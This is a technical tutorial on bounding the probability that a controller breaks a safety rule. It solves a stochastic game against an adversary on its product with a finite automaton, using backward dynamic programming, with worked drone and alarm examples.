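# Bounding the probability of unsafe behaviour by dynamic programming on the product of a stochastic game and an automaton

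## The game, the controller and the rule to be kept

Probabilistic safety verification, a field between control theory and computer science, is the calculation of how likely a system is to break a safety rule. A typical result is that, under stated assumptions, the probability of a violation within a given number of steps is at most 1 per cent. One way to obtain such a result is to treat the system as a game against an opponent and solve the game by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step to the first. This method applies to hand-designed controllers and, with some additions, to trained ones such as neural networks.

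*Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drone that follows a ground vehicle and is steered with the help of a neural network. The drone must stay within half a metre of the vehicle along each horizontal axis. The driver may accelerate or brake freely within limits, and may be trying to shake the drone off. Random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, add noise. The question is how likely the drone is to leave its permitted distance at some point within one minute.

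Along one axis the model fits on two lines. Let r be the position of the drone relative to the vehicle in metres, v the relative velocity, u the acceleration of the drone and w that of the vehicle. One step of 0.1 seconds then gives

r(next) = r + 0.1 v + 0.005 (u − w) + noise

v(next) = v + 0.1 (u − w) + noise

The drone can accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² in either direction and the vehicle at up to 0.6 m/s², so without noise the drone should win easily. But every step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 metres in position and 0.045 m/s in velocity. Without correction, this noise would give the relative velocity a standard deviation of about 1.1 m/s by the end of the minute, and at that speed the drone crosses half a metre in under half a second.

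### Why test flights do not settle the matter

Repeated test flights can bound the probability of a violation, but only for drivers who behave like the driver in the tests. If n independent flights all stay within the limit, that probability is below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 300 flights without a violation give an upper bound of about 1 per cent.

This restriction matters, as the simulations by Zhong and colleagues illustrate. They had no closed formula for the worst possible driving, so they had the vehicle draw its acceleration uniformly at random from the permitted range. The chance that ten successive draws, which cover one second of driving, all fall in the top tenth of the range is one in ten billion. Such a second would most likely not occur once in the 100,000 minutes they simulated, but any driver who holds the accelerator fully down for a second produces it.

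For a controller with a simple formula, an engineer can sometimes close this gap with a proof. A learned controller, meaning one obtained by training, comes with no such proof. *Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes controllers built on deep neural networks as typically very complex and very hard to verify formally. A learned controller also depends on the model used to train it. The one in the 2022 study did worse on the physical drone than in simulation, which the researchers attributed to a mismatch between the two. A calculated bound has the same problem because it also relies on a model, but it does not depend on how the driver happened to behave during the tests.

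### The stochastic game

A stochastic game is a model in which the controller's action, the adversary's action and chance together determine the next state. It has these parts:

- a set X of states. A state must hold everything that bears on what can happen next. For the drone, position alone is not enough, because a drone near the limit and moving inwards faces a different future from one moving outwards; the state is the pair (r, v).
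- a set U of actions for the controller and a set W of actions for the adversary, here the two ranges of acceleration.
- transition probabilities T(x′ | x, u, w), the probability that the next state is x′ if the present state is x and the players choose u and w. For every x, u and w they add up to 1. Where the states form a continuum, T gives the probability of landing in a region, and integrals take the place of sums.

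The controller and the adversary are the two players, which many papers call Player I and Player II. The controller tries to keep the safety rule, and the adversary is assumed to try to break it. The real driver need not be hostile, but this assumption makes the result hold for every way of driving within the limits, including the clumsy and the malicious. One could instead treat the driver as another source of noise, but that would not represent a driver who deliberately waits until the drone is close to the limit and then brakes. Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues make a more general objection in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, arguing that random noise does not adequately model a rational agent with competing aims. They give network security and pursuit as examples.

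A run is one complete history of the game, the sequence x_0, u_0, w_0, x_1, u_1, w_1 and so on up to x_H. The horizon H is the number of steps over which the guarantee must hold; one minute in steps of 0.1 seconds gives H = 600. Any statement about risk is incomplete without the horizon. A system with a 0.01 per cent chance of failure at each step has about a 5.8 per cent chance of failing within 600 steps. To keep the risk over the whole minute to 1 per cent, the average chance of failure per step must be less than 0.002 per cent.

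### Policies

A policy is a rule that picks an action. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time, so it can be written as H tables, one for each step, that each assign an action to every state. The time matters because the best action can depend on how many steps are left. With one step left, the drone only has to be inside the limit at the next instant, but with 500 steps left it should move back towards the middle.

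A history-dependent policy may use the whole run so far. For example, the driver might watch how the drone responds to gentle braking and choose his next move accordingly. A feed-forward neural network that receives only the current state always gives the same output for the same state, so it is a Markov policy that ignores the time. A network with internal memory is history-dependent.

A policy can also be deterministic, picking one action, or randomised, assigning a probability to each action. Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, use the most general definition, in which a policy, which they call a strategy, maps the whole finite history to a probability distribution over actions.

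The number of policies grows very quickly. A game with 10 states, 2 actions for the controller and 5 steps has 2^10 = 1,024 possible tables for a single step and 2^50, about a million billion, deterministic Markov policies. If the action may depend on the whole sequence of states so far, the number rises to 2^111,110. Even in this small example, nobody can try them all, let alone pair each one with every policy of the adversary, but backward computation avoids the enumeration.

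The controller follows a policy ρ and the adversary follows a policy λ. If ρ is fixed and λ is left open, the adversary is the only remaining player and the game becomes a Markov decision process. Once both policies and a start state are fixed, only chance remains, and every set of runs has a definite probability. Statements such as "the drone leaves its limit with probability 0.3 per cent" make sense only under these conditions.

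### Safety and reachability

Let A be the set of safe states, for the drone all those with r between −0.5 and 0.5. A safety question asks for the probability that the state stays in A at every step from 0 to H. A reachability question asks for the probability that the state enters some set at some step. Each run either stays in A throughout or reaches the outside of A at least once, never both, and so

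P(stay in A) = 1 − P(reach the outside of A).

Abate, Prandini and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, build their theory on this identity, for systems with a controller and noise but no adversary. It survives the arrival of an adversary. The driver who makes staying in A least likely is the same driver who makes leaving it most likely, and a controller that maximises the guaranteed safety also minimises the guaranteed risk:

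max over ρ of min over λ of P(stay in A) = 1 − min over ρ of max over λ of P(reach the outside of A).

A controller's worst-case violation probability is the largest probability, over all permitted adversaries, that the rule is broken. The goal is to choose a controller that makes this probability small.

Some rules do not have the form "stay in A". On the second axis, the drone of Zhong and colleagues must obey a stricter rule. Once it comes within 0.3 metres of the vehicle, it must be within 0.4 metres one step later and within 0.45 metres the step after that. Whether a distance of 0.42 metres breaks this rule depends on the distances at earlier steps, and a finite automaton can record the necessary history.

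### Cost-to-go

The backward computation centres on a function called the cost-to-go. The term comes from optimal control, the theory of steering a system at the least cost, where it means the cost incurred from a given state onwards, such as the fuel an aircraft needs to finish its route.

Safety fits this scheme if a run has cost 1 when it breaks the rule and 0 when it does not. The expected cost is then 1 × P(violation) + 0 × P(no violation), which is the probability of a violation, so a method that minimises expected cost also minimises risk. Abate and colleagues assign 1 to each step at which the state is unsafe and 0 to every other step, and take the maximum as the cost of the run. They could not use the sum, because it counts every unsafe step. If one run in a hundred leaves the safe set and stays outside for 50 steps, the expected sum is 0.5, while the expected maximum is 0.01, the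 probability of a violation.

Let V_n(x) be the cost-to-go from state x with n steps left, when the controller plays as well as possible and the adversary does it as much harm as possible. With no steps left, V_0(x) is 1 outside A and 0 inside. For one step, V_1 follows directly from the drone's equations. Suppose the drone is 0.48 metres ahead of the vehicle and drawing away at 0.2 m/s. Its next position is 0.5 + 0.005 (u − w) plus noise, almost exactly on the limit. The driver's worst action is to brake at the full 0.6 m/s². If the drone does not react, its expected position is 0.503 metres and it breaks the rule with a probability of about 77 per cent. If the drone brakes at its own maximum of 2.5 m/s², its expected position is 0.4905 metres. The noise would then have to exceed 2.4 standard deviations to break the rule, so the probability falls to about 0.9 per cent, which is V_1 for this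 state. Had the driver accelerated instead, the same action by the drone would have left a risk of only 0.005 per cent.

V_n(x) never falls as n grows, because a longer stretch includes every opportunity for a violation that a shorter one has. It can rise abruptly, for example when a drone is 0.4 metres ahead of the vehicle and drawing away at 0.8 m/s. If the drone brakes as hard as it can and the driver brakes too, the drone is almost certainly still inside the limit after one step, at about 0.47 metres, and almost certainly outside it after two, at about 0.52. If V_H(x) is at most 0.01, some controller starting from x can hold the risk to 1 per cent over the whole horizon, however the vehicle is driven; from any other state, no controller can.

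### Upper bounds for rules, lower bounds for tasks

V_H can rarely be computed exactly for a system like the drone, which has a continuum of states, so a safety rule calls for an upper bound on the probability of violation. Suppose the true worst-case probability is 0.8 per cent. A calculated bound of 1.5 per cent is pessimistic but still true, and at worst it leads a designer to reject a controller that was good enough. A figure of 0.5 per cent would be closer to the true value but useless as a guarantee, because it understates the risk.

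For a task, by contrast, the designer needs a lower bound on the probability of success, because an overestimate would make the controller seem more reliable than it is. Kamgarpour and colleagues also consider a drone and a ground vehicle, but their drone must reach a small hover region, within 0.2 metres of the vehicle on each axis and at low relative speed, without straying further than 1.2 metres on the way. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Automata-Based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems*, accordingly state two separate problems, a lower bound on satisfaction for tasks and an upper bound on violation for safety rules. The two calculations are easy to confuse because they look much alike. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains, for systems without players, that the one-step formulas for safety and for reaching a target while avoiding danger have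 a similar form, but the approximations have to err in opposite directions.

### Where the method comes from

Shapley introduced the game model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's players collected rewards at each step, and he assumed that play ends with probability 1, a condition that *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming; his *The theory of dynamic programming* is cited in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014). Much later, researchers moved from rewards to the probability of staying safe in work on stochastic hybrid systems. The state of such a system combines continuous quantities with a discrete mode, such as room temperatures and a heater that is on or off. In 2006, Amin,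 Abate and colleagues treated safety verification as an optimal control problem in *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, and Abate and colleagues worked out the theory in 2008. Kamgarpour and colleagues added a rational adversary in 2011. Zhong and colleagues (2021) also study games with continuous states, but they express the rule as a finite automaton, so it can depend on the past of a run as well as its present state. For such rules, they claim less pessimistic guarantees than earlier methods gave.

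## Combining the system with an automaton

Consider a system with two states, N for normal and A for an alarm zone, and the rule that it must never be in the alarm zone twice in a row. (From here on, A stands for the alarm zone, not the set of safe states.) The runs N, A and A, A both end in state A, but only the second breaks the rule, so we can't tell from the current state alone whether a violation has happened. The rule also can't be written as "stay in a safe set", because none of the four subsets of the states expresses it. Staying in {N, A} forbids nothing, staying in {N} forbids even a single alarm, and {A} and the empty set rule out normal operation.

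Tasks raise the same difficulty. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) describes an underwater robot that has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order. The robot's position does not show which of these it has already visited.

To check the alarm rule, we only need to know whether the last state was A and whether a violation has already happened. A deterministic finite automaton can keep track of both. Storing the whole run would also work, but the number of possible histories doubles with every step.

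### The automaton and its labels

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a finite machine that reads symbols one at a time. It consists of

- a finite set Q of states, with a start state q0;
- an alphabet Π, the finite set of labels it can read;
- a transition function τ, where τ(q, σ) is the one state that follows q when the automaton reads the label σ;
- a set F of marked states, which most papers call accepting states.

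The function τ must be defined for every pair of automaton state and label. A labelling function L connects the automaton to the system by assigning a label to each system state. In the alarm example, each system state is its own label, and the automaton has three states. Its only marked state is called F, as is the set of marked states.

| State | Meaning | Next state on label N | Next state on label A |
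|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | last label not A, or nothing read yet | q0 | q1 |
| q1 | last label A | q0 | F |
| F | A has occurred twice running | F | F |

When states are continuous, the labels also reduce infinitely many values to a few. Zhong and colleagues (2021) consider a system whose output is a single number. If the output starts between 0 and 2, it must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 steps; if it starts between −1.8 and 0, it must stay between −1.8 and 1.8. Whether an output of 1.9 is a violation therefore depends on where the run began, so the automaton stores this. Five labels are enough, one for each interval that matters.

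The drone's rule on its second axis, which sets tighter limits for two steps after a close approach, requires four automaton states. The outer limit of 0.5 metres always applies. In the table, "close" means that the last distance was at most 0.3 metres, "recent" means that the second-to-last distance was at most 0.3 metres but the last was greater, and "free" means that only the outer limit applies.

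| State | up to 0.3 m | 0.3 to 0.4 m | 0.4 to 0.45 m | 0.45 to 0.5 m | over 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | close | free | free | free | F |
| close | close | recent | F | F | F |
| recent | close | free | free | F | F |
| F | F | F | F | F | F |

A distance of 0.42 metres breaks the rule only if the automaton is in the state "close".

### Building the product game

The product game runs the system and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (x, q) of a system state and an automaton state, and the two players keep the actions they had. The start state is

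(x0, τ(q0, L(x0))),

and the transition probabilities are

T̄((x′, q′) | (x, q), u, w) = T(x′ | x, u, w) if q′ = τ(q, L(x′)), and 0 otherwise.

Chance and the players' actions determine the system's next state exactly as before, and the automaton then moves deterministically. For given x, q, u and w, the probabilities of the pairs (x′, q′) still add up to 1 because each x′ goes with exactly one q′.

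In the start state, the automaton has already read the label of x0. If the game began in (x0, q0) and the automaton read only the labels from x1 onwards, the run A, A would end in q1 and the violation would go undetected. Lu and Kamgarpour (2020), in *Safe Mission Planning under Dynamical Uncertainties*, leave the first label unread in their model of a robot that crosses an area with a spreading hazard, which works if the initial automaton state already fits the robot's starting position. In other papers, the automaton reads the label of the state the system is leaving. This one-step delay is harmless over an infinite run, but with a horizon of H steps, a violation at step H would go undetected.

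For the alarm example there are six pairs on paper. Two of them, (N, q1) and (A, q0), never occur, because the automaton has always just read the label of the current state. The pairs (N, F) and (A, F) can be merged into a single state F, since nothing that happens after a violation can undo it. Three states remain:

- (N, q0), from which a move to N leads back to (N, q0) and a move to A leads to (A, q1);
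- (A, q1), from which a move to N leads to (N, q0) and a move to A leads to F;
- F, which the game never leaves.

How likely these moves are, and how far each player can influence them, is left open until the backward computation.

The product has at most |X| × |Q| states, and |Q| is often the smaller factor. Lu and Kamgarpour describe the hazard with one bit per grid cell, so a ten-by-ten grid has 2^100 possible hazards, while a mission with a few targets needs only a handful of automaton states.

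### Why the product gives the right probability

Fix a policy for each player and a start state x0, and let x0, u0, w0, x1, …, xH be any run. Let s0 = τ(q0, L(x0)) and s(k+1) = τ(s(k), L(x(k+1))), so that s(k) is the automaton's state after it reads the label of x(k). Since τ gives exactly one state for each pair, the run determines exactly one sequence s0, …, sH and hence one run of the product. Deleting the automaton states from the product run recovers the original run, so different runs give different product runs.

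Corresponding runs also have the same probability in both games. If the sets of states and actions are finite, the probability of a run is a product with three factors per step: the probability that the controller picks u(k), the probability that the adversary picks w(k), and T(x(k+1) | x(k), u(k), w(k)). The players' factors are the same in the product game because the system's run determines the automaton states, which therefore give the players no extra information. The third factor is the same by the definition of T̄. Any sequence of pairs whose automaton states differ from those determined by the system's run has probability 0, because one of its factors is 0. For continuous states, the argument is the same with integrals in place of sums.

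By construction, the automaton enters F at the first step at which the labels so far break the rule. Adding up the probabilities of all runs that do so gives

P(the rule is broken within H steps) = P(the product reaches F within H steps).

This holds for every pair of policies, so it also holds for the best controller against the worst adversary.

### Policies on the product are policies with memory

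A Markov policy on the product picks an action from x, q and the time. On the real system, the controller runs the automaton alongside, updates q with every new label and looks up the action. On the system alone, this policy is history-dependent, but its memory takes only |Q| values. Conversely, any controller whose memory changes in step with the automaton is a Markov policy on the product. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (Haesaert and Soudjani, 2018) defines control strategies this way, with a memory state that changes at each step and determines the action. A Markov policy on the system is the special case in which the memory has a single value.

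In the alarm example, this memory does not help the controller choose actions. As long as the rule has not been violated, N always occurs with q0 and A with q1, so the automaton only detects the violation. The memory does help the drone's controller, because when the drone is at 0.35 metres, its next distance may be up to 0.5 metres if the automaton is in "free", but only up to 0.45 metres if it is in "recent". A controller that uses only position and velocity cannot distinguish the two cases, so it would have to brake for the stricter one every time.

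### Bad prefixes, good prefixes and temporal logic

Such an automaton represents a safety rule, which is a rule where every violating run has a bad prefix. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines a bad prefix as a finite sequence of labels that no infinite continuation can turn into a permitted run. For the alarm rule, the bad prefixes are the sequences that contain A, A. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so F can be absorbing. The game has then reached F within H steps exactly when it is in F at step H.

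Tasks instead have good prefixes, which are finite sequences that complete the task whatever follows. For example, the robot completes its tour once it has seen both the wreck and the fish. The product is built the same way as for a safety rule, but F means success instead of failure.

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Deciding whether an arbitrary formula expresses a safety rule is hard (PSPACE-complete), but one can check a sufficient condition by looking at the formula. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, push all negations inwards until they stand only in front of basic statements. If the formula then contains no "until", and therefore no "eventually", it is safe. If it contains no "release", the dual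 of "until", and therefore no "always", it is co-safe, meaning that every run that satisfies it has a good prefix. The negation of a safe formula is co-safe, and its good prefixes are the bad prefixes of the original formula.

The alarm rule is "always, if A, then at the next step not A". Under the definitions in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2023), the ordinary "next" requires that a next step exists, so the finite run N, A would fail the formula even though no second alarm has happened. The designer must instead use the "weak next", which is true at the end of a run.

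A worse mistake is to compile the safety rule itself and then ask whether the system reaches a marked state. When a system keeps running, the usual convention counts a finite-run formula as satisfied once some prefix satisfies it, so a single normal step satisfies "always not A", whatever comes later. The formula to compile is the negation of the rule, here "eventually A, and A again at the next step", because the prefixes that satisfy it are exactly the bad ones. Tools such as SPOT can translate it. According to *LTL to Deterministic Emerson-Lei Automata* (2017), most automata that the available translations produce for safety formulas have a single rejecting sink, which corresponds to the state F here.

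### How large the automaton can become

The automaton for a short formula can be very large. Kupferman and Vardi prove that an automaton recognising the bad prefixes of a safety formula of length n may need a number of states that is doubly exponential in roughly the square root of n, and that a number doubly exponential in n is always enough.

The proof rests on an example that can be retold with a robot, n rooms and a bell. The first event after the first bell must be a second bell or the robot's return to a room it has already visited. Until the first bell rings, the automaton has to store which rooms the robot has visited, and there are 2^n possible sets, more than a million for 20 rooms. If each room instead has a code of n binary digits, which the automaton reads one at a time, there are 2^n codes and 2^(2^n) sets of codes, over four billion for n = 5, while the length of the formula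 grows only with the square of n.

To avoid this growth, Kupferman and Vardi also consider automata that accept at least one bad prefix of every violating run but not necessarily all of them. These work nearly as well for ordinary verification, but with a fixed horizon they may detect a violation too late. One of their examples accepts one step after the violation, so a violation at step H would not count, and the calculated probability would no longer be an upper bound. The alarm rule and the drone's rule avoid the whole problem because they look back only one or two steps.

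### Why the automaton must be deterministic

A nondeterministic automaton may have several next states for the same label, and it accepts a sequence if at least one series of choices ends in a marked state. Such automata can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones, which is a reason to consider using one in the product.

Suppose that a system starts in state C and a fair coin then sends it to N or A. On reading C, the automaton may go to state g or state h. From g, the label N leads to F, which stands for a violation, and A leads to a dead end. From h, A leads to F and N leads to a dead end. The automaton accepts both C, N and C, A, so the true probability of a violation is 1. In the product, however, the choice between g and h has to be made before the coin is tossed, so either choice leads to F with probability 1/2. Even an adversary trying to reach F cannot do better, because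 it cannot foresee the coin. If ten such guesses had to be right in a row, the calculated probability of a violation would be 1 in 1,024, even though a violation is certain to happen.

Without an adversary, the largest probability of acceptance in the product equals the true one if the automaton is deterministic, and can be lower but never higher if it is nondeterministic. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives an example where the true probability is 1 and the product value is 2/3. In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019), an automaton must predict infinitely many coin flips, and the product value drops to 0. For a safety rule, such an underestimate means that the product value is no longer an upper bound on the risk.

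The standard fix is the subset construction, which tracks the set of all states the nondeterministic automaton could be in. After C, this set is {g, h}, and the next set contains F whichever way the coin lands. An automaton with n states can require up to 2^n sets.

Some nondeterministic automata are safe to use without this repair. Schewe and colleagues distinguish automata that are "good for MDPs", where the choices can be made step by step against chance alone, from those that are "good for games", where this also works against an opponent. The second requirement is stricter because an opponent can exploit a wrong guess at once. Against chance, an infinite run eventually settles in a part of the system where the same choices recur, so a player can make up for a wrong guess later. A finite horizon limits the chances to do so, which makes a DFA the simplest safe choice for the games considered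 here.

### Rules about infinite runs

A DFA cannot express a rule if no finite run is enough to show whether the rule holds. "Every alarm eventually clears" is such a rule, because a system that has spent 10,000 steps in A may still return to N, and a system that has always returned to N may later get stuck in A.

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if it visits marked states infinitely often. To require that normal labels occur infinitely often, it is enough to mark q0, the state after a normal label. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some rules about infinite runs, such as "from some point on there are no more alarms". A parity automaton can express this rule. It gives each state a number and accepts if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even, so q0 gets 0 and q1, the state after an alarm, gets 1. Hahn and colleagues point out, however, that parity conditions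 have no natural translation into rewards for training.

Over a finite horizon, a designer can often replace "eventually" with a deadline. Zhu and colleagues motivate their safety formulas this way, since many applications must specify by when something good will happen. "Every alarm clears within k steps" is a safety rule, and a DFA for it needs k + 2 states: one for normal operation, k to count the steps spent in the alarm zone, and F. This DFA allows k consecutive alarms and treats the next one as a violation, so the rule against two alarms in a row is the case k = 1.

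## Computing the probability of violation backwards from the horizon

A run of the product game has broken the rule exactly when it has reached F. With no steps left, the probability of a violation is therefore 1 if the run is in F and 0 if it is in any other state. From these values one can calculate the probabilities with one step left, then those with two steps left, and so on back to the start.

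### One step back

Each round of the calculation uses the law of total probability. To find the probability of an event, one splits the possibilities into cases and averages the event's probability over them, weighting each case by how likely it is. Here the cases are the possible next states.

Suppose first that both players follow fixed Markov policies on the product game. Let V_n(x, q) be the probability that the product is in F by the end of the n steps that remain. In F this probability is always 1. Outside F,

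V_(n+1)(x, q) = Σ T(x′ | x, u, w) · V_n(x′, τ(q, L(x′))),

where the sum runs over all system states x′, and u and w are the actions that the two policies pick in (x, q) with n + 1 steps left. There is no need to sum over automaton states as well, because τ determines the one that goes with each x′.

Papers number the steps differently but compute the same probabilities. Here, n counts the steps that remain, so with n + 1 steps left the time is k = H − n − 1. *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, by Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, indexes the cost-to-go function by time and counts down from the horizon. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses n for the number of steps already taken.

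### Adding the players' choices

Write E_n(x, q, u, w) for the sum above, the expected value of V_n at the next product state. Every version of the recursion starts from V_0 = 1 on F and 0 elsewhere, and keeps the value 1 on F. Outside F, the versions differ in who still has a choice:

- **Both policies fixed:** V_(n+1)(x, q) = E_n(x, q, u, w), with u and w taken from the two policies.
- **Controller fixed, adversary worst:** V_(n+1)(x, q) = max over w of E_n(x, q, u, w), with u taken from the controller's policy.
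- **Controller best, adversary worst:** V_(n+1)(x, q) = min over u of max over w of E_n(x, q, u, w).

Each right-hand side is a Bellman operator, a rule that turns V_n into V_(n+1). For any fixed controller, the recursion gives the worst-case probability of violation. The min-max version also constructs a controller, which plays the action that attains the minimum.

In the min-max version, the maximum is inside the minimum, so the adversary picks w after seeing u. The controller therefore chooses the action that minimises the probability of violation under the adversary's worst reply. Zhong et al. and Ding et al. both assume this order, which makes the game a Stackelberg game with the controller as leader. If the players move simultaneously, a solver has to find the value of a small matrix game in every state at every step. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020)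 does this. The operators of Zhong et al. also contain two error terms for continuous systems, and they reduce to the formulas above when both terms are zero.

### The alarm example in numbers

We now add a controller and an adversary to the alarm system from the previous section. The controller chooses to act cautiously or briskly, and the adversary sees this choice before choosing to push or hold back. The table gives the probability that the next state is A.

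| Present state | Controller's action | Adversary pushes | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | cautious | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| N | brisk | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A | cautious | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A | brisk | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Caution therefore pays in N, but in A it leaves the system open to a push. Let V_n(N) and V_n(A) stand for the values at (N, q0) and (A, q1). From A, a move to A is a second alarm in a row and leads to F, where the value is 1. If p is the probability in the table, the expected values are

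(1 − p) · V_n(N) + p · V_n(A) from N, and

(1 − p) · V_n(N) + p · 1 from A.

With one step left, the value from N is 0 whatever the players do, since one step cannot produce two alarms. From A, the cautious action leads to a violation with probability 0.5 if the adversary pushes, and the brisk action does so with probability 0.3. The controller therefore chooses the brisk action, so V_1(A) = 0.3.

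With two steps left, the cautious action from N gives at worst 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the brisk one 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so V_2(N) = 0.06. From A the value is still 0.3, because a system that gets back to N has only one step left and can no longer break the rule.

**With three steps left**, V_3(N) = 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.108, again with the cautious action, and V_3(A) = 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 = 0.342, with the brisk action. The value at A has now risen because a system that moves to N has time for two more alarms.

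**Four steps left.** V_4(N) = 0.8 × 0.108 + 0.2 × 0.342 = 0.1548, and V_4(A) = 0.7 × 0.108 + 0.3 = 0.3756.

The next table shows both actions at every step, each against the adversary's worst reply. The smaller number in each pair is the value of the game at that step.

| Steps left | N, cautious | N, brisk | A, cautious | A, brisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | **0.3** |
| 2 | **0.06** | 0.12 | 0.5 | **0.3** |
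| 3 | **0.108** | 0.156 | 0.53 | **0.342** |
| 4 | **0.1548** | 0.2016 | 0.554 | **0.3756** |

The bold entries also give the controller's policy. In A, it acts briskly with one to four steps left. In N, it acts cautiously with two to four steps left and can take either action with one step left.

Counting runs gives the same result. If the controller follows this policy from N and the adversary always pushes, there are sixteen possible sequences of four labels, and eight of them never have two alarms in a row. The probabilities of these eight add up to 0.8452, so the probability of a violation is 0.1548. Such a count would be impractical over hundreds of steps, but the recursion needs only one round per step.

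Applying the recursion to fixed controllers shows how much the right policy reduces the risk. Over four steps from N, the worst-case probability of violation is 0.254 for a controller that is always cautious and 0.2688 for one that is always brisk. Switching between the two actions according to the state lowers this probability to 0.1548.

### When the best action depends on the time

In the alarm example the same two actions are best at every step, but in general the best action can depend on how many steps are left. Suppose a machine breaks its safety rule with probability 0.02 in each step it runs. The controller can also shut it down, which takes one step and carries a risk of 0.05, after which no violation can occur. With one step left, it is better to keep running (0.02 against 0.05), and likewise with two (0.0396 against 0.05). With three steps left, running to the end carries a risk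 of 0.0588, so the controller should shut the machine down at once.

A rule based only on the machine's state cannot make this switch. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) describes the same effect for systems without an adversary. Without a bound on time or cost, the best action to reach a goal can depend on the state alone, but with a bound it may also depend on how much of the budget is left.

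### Tasks, and targets with danger on the way

For a task, F stands for success, and the players exchange aims. The controller now maximises and the adversary minimises. The start values stay the same, and outside F

V_(n+1)(x, q) = max over u of min over w of E_n(x, q, u, w).

V_H is then the largest probability of success that a controller can guarantee.

Mixing up the two versions can lead to a serious underestimate. Programming the alarm example so that both players minimise gives 0.0558 after four steps from N. This is the risk when the adversary helps the controller, and it is little more than a third of the true worst case.

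In many tasks, the system must reach a target set K and also avoid danger by staying in a safe set K′ until it gets there. Ding and colleagues compute the guaranteed probability of such a reach-avoid task directly on the system's states. The value is 1 in K and 0 outside K′, and it follows the max-min rule in the rest of K′. An automaton makes this separate formula unnecessary. It moves to a trap state if the system leaves K′ before reaching K, and the recursion assigns the trap the value 0 because no path leads from it to F.

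Zhong and colleagues (2021) study a drone task of this kind, in which the drone must come within half a metre of the vehicle in 5 seconds without first straying more than a metre away. The automaton needs only three states: under way, success and trap. If the drone starts 0.6 metres from the vehicle and is drifting away at 0.1 m/s, their controller succeeds with a probability of at least 94.77 per cent.

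Ding and colleagues also work out a single step by hand. In one mode of their example, the position v becomes 2v + a + d + noise, where the controller's action a and the adversary's action d lie between −1 and 1, and the noise is uniform on the same interval. The target runs from −1/4 to 1/4 and the safe set from −2 to 2.

If v lies outside the target but within 1/2 of the origin, the controller's best action is a = −2v, which cancels the term 2v. The adversary then adds 1 or −1. If it adds 1, the next position is uniform between 0 and 2 and hits the target with probability 1/8. Without an adversary, the position would be uniform between −1 and 1, and the probability would be 1/4. Beyond v = 1/2, the controller can no longer cancel 2v, and its probability of hitting the target against the adversary is 5/8 − v until it reaches zero at v = 5/8. The same holds for negative v, by symmetry.

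### Why no adversary can exceed the computed number

In the recursion, the adversary chooses an action based only on the current product state, the time and the controller's action. A real opponent may also remember the whole run, bluff or randomise, but none of this lets it raise the probability of violation further. The proof uses two inductions on the number of steps left. Let s denote a product state (x, q), and let ρ* be the controller's policy from the min-max recursion.

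If the controller follows ρ*, the probability of a violation after any history that ends in s with n steps left is at most V_n(s), whatever the adversary does.

With no steps left, the run is over and the probability equals V_0(s). Now assume that the claim holds for n steps, and consider a history h that ends in a state s outside F with n + 1 steps left. (In F the value is 1, which nothing can exceed.) The controller plays the action u* from its table. The adversary knows h and u* and picks each action w with some probability λ(w | h, u*). By assumption, the probability of a violation from the next state s′ is at most V_n(s′), even though the history is now longer. The probability of a violation from s is therefore at most

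Σ over w of λ(w | h, u*) · E_n(s, u*, w).

This is a weighted average of the numbers E_n(s, u*, w), so it is at most the largest of them, max over w of E_n(s, u*, w). That maximum equals V_(n+1)(s) because u* attains the minimum. So the claim holds for n + 1 steps.

The adversary's memory and coin tosses affect only the weights λ it puts on its actions, and a mixture of actions is never worse for the controller than the single worst action.

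**No controller can do better.** Let the adversary always respond to u with an action w that maximises E_n(s, u, w). We claim that against this adversary every controller, with or without memory and randomisation, has a violation probability of at least V_n(s).

Again this is clear for n = 0. With n + 1 steps left, suppose the controller picks each action u with probability ρ(u | h). The probability of a violation is then at least

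Σ over u of ρ(u | h) · max over w of E_n(s, u, w),

and an average is never below its smallest term, here the min-max value V_(n+1)(s).

Together the two claims show that ρ* attains V_H exactly, and that no policy does better than the best deterministic Markov policy on the product. Ding and colleagues prove both claims for Markov policies in games with continuous states. To ensure that a best action exists, they assume that the action sets are compact and that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. Both assumptions hold automatically in a finite game. For systems without an adversary, *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* also proves that Markov policies suffice.

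In the alarm example, one can check a few opponents against the computed controller over four steps from N.

| Adversary | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| never pushes | 0.0834 |
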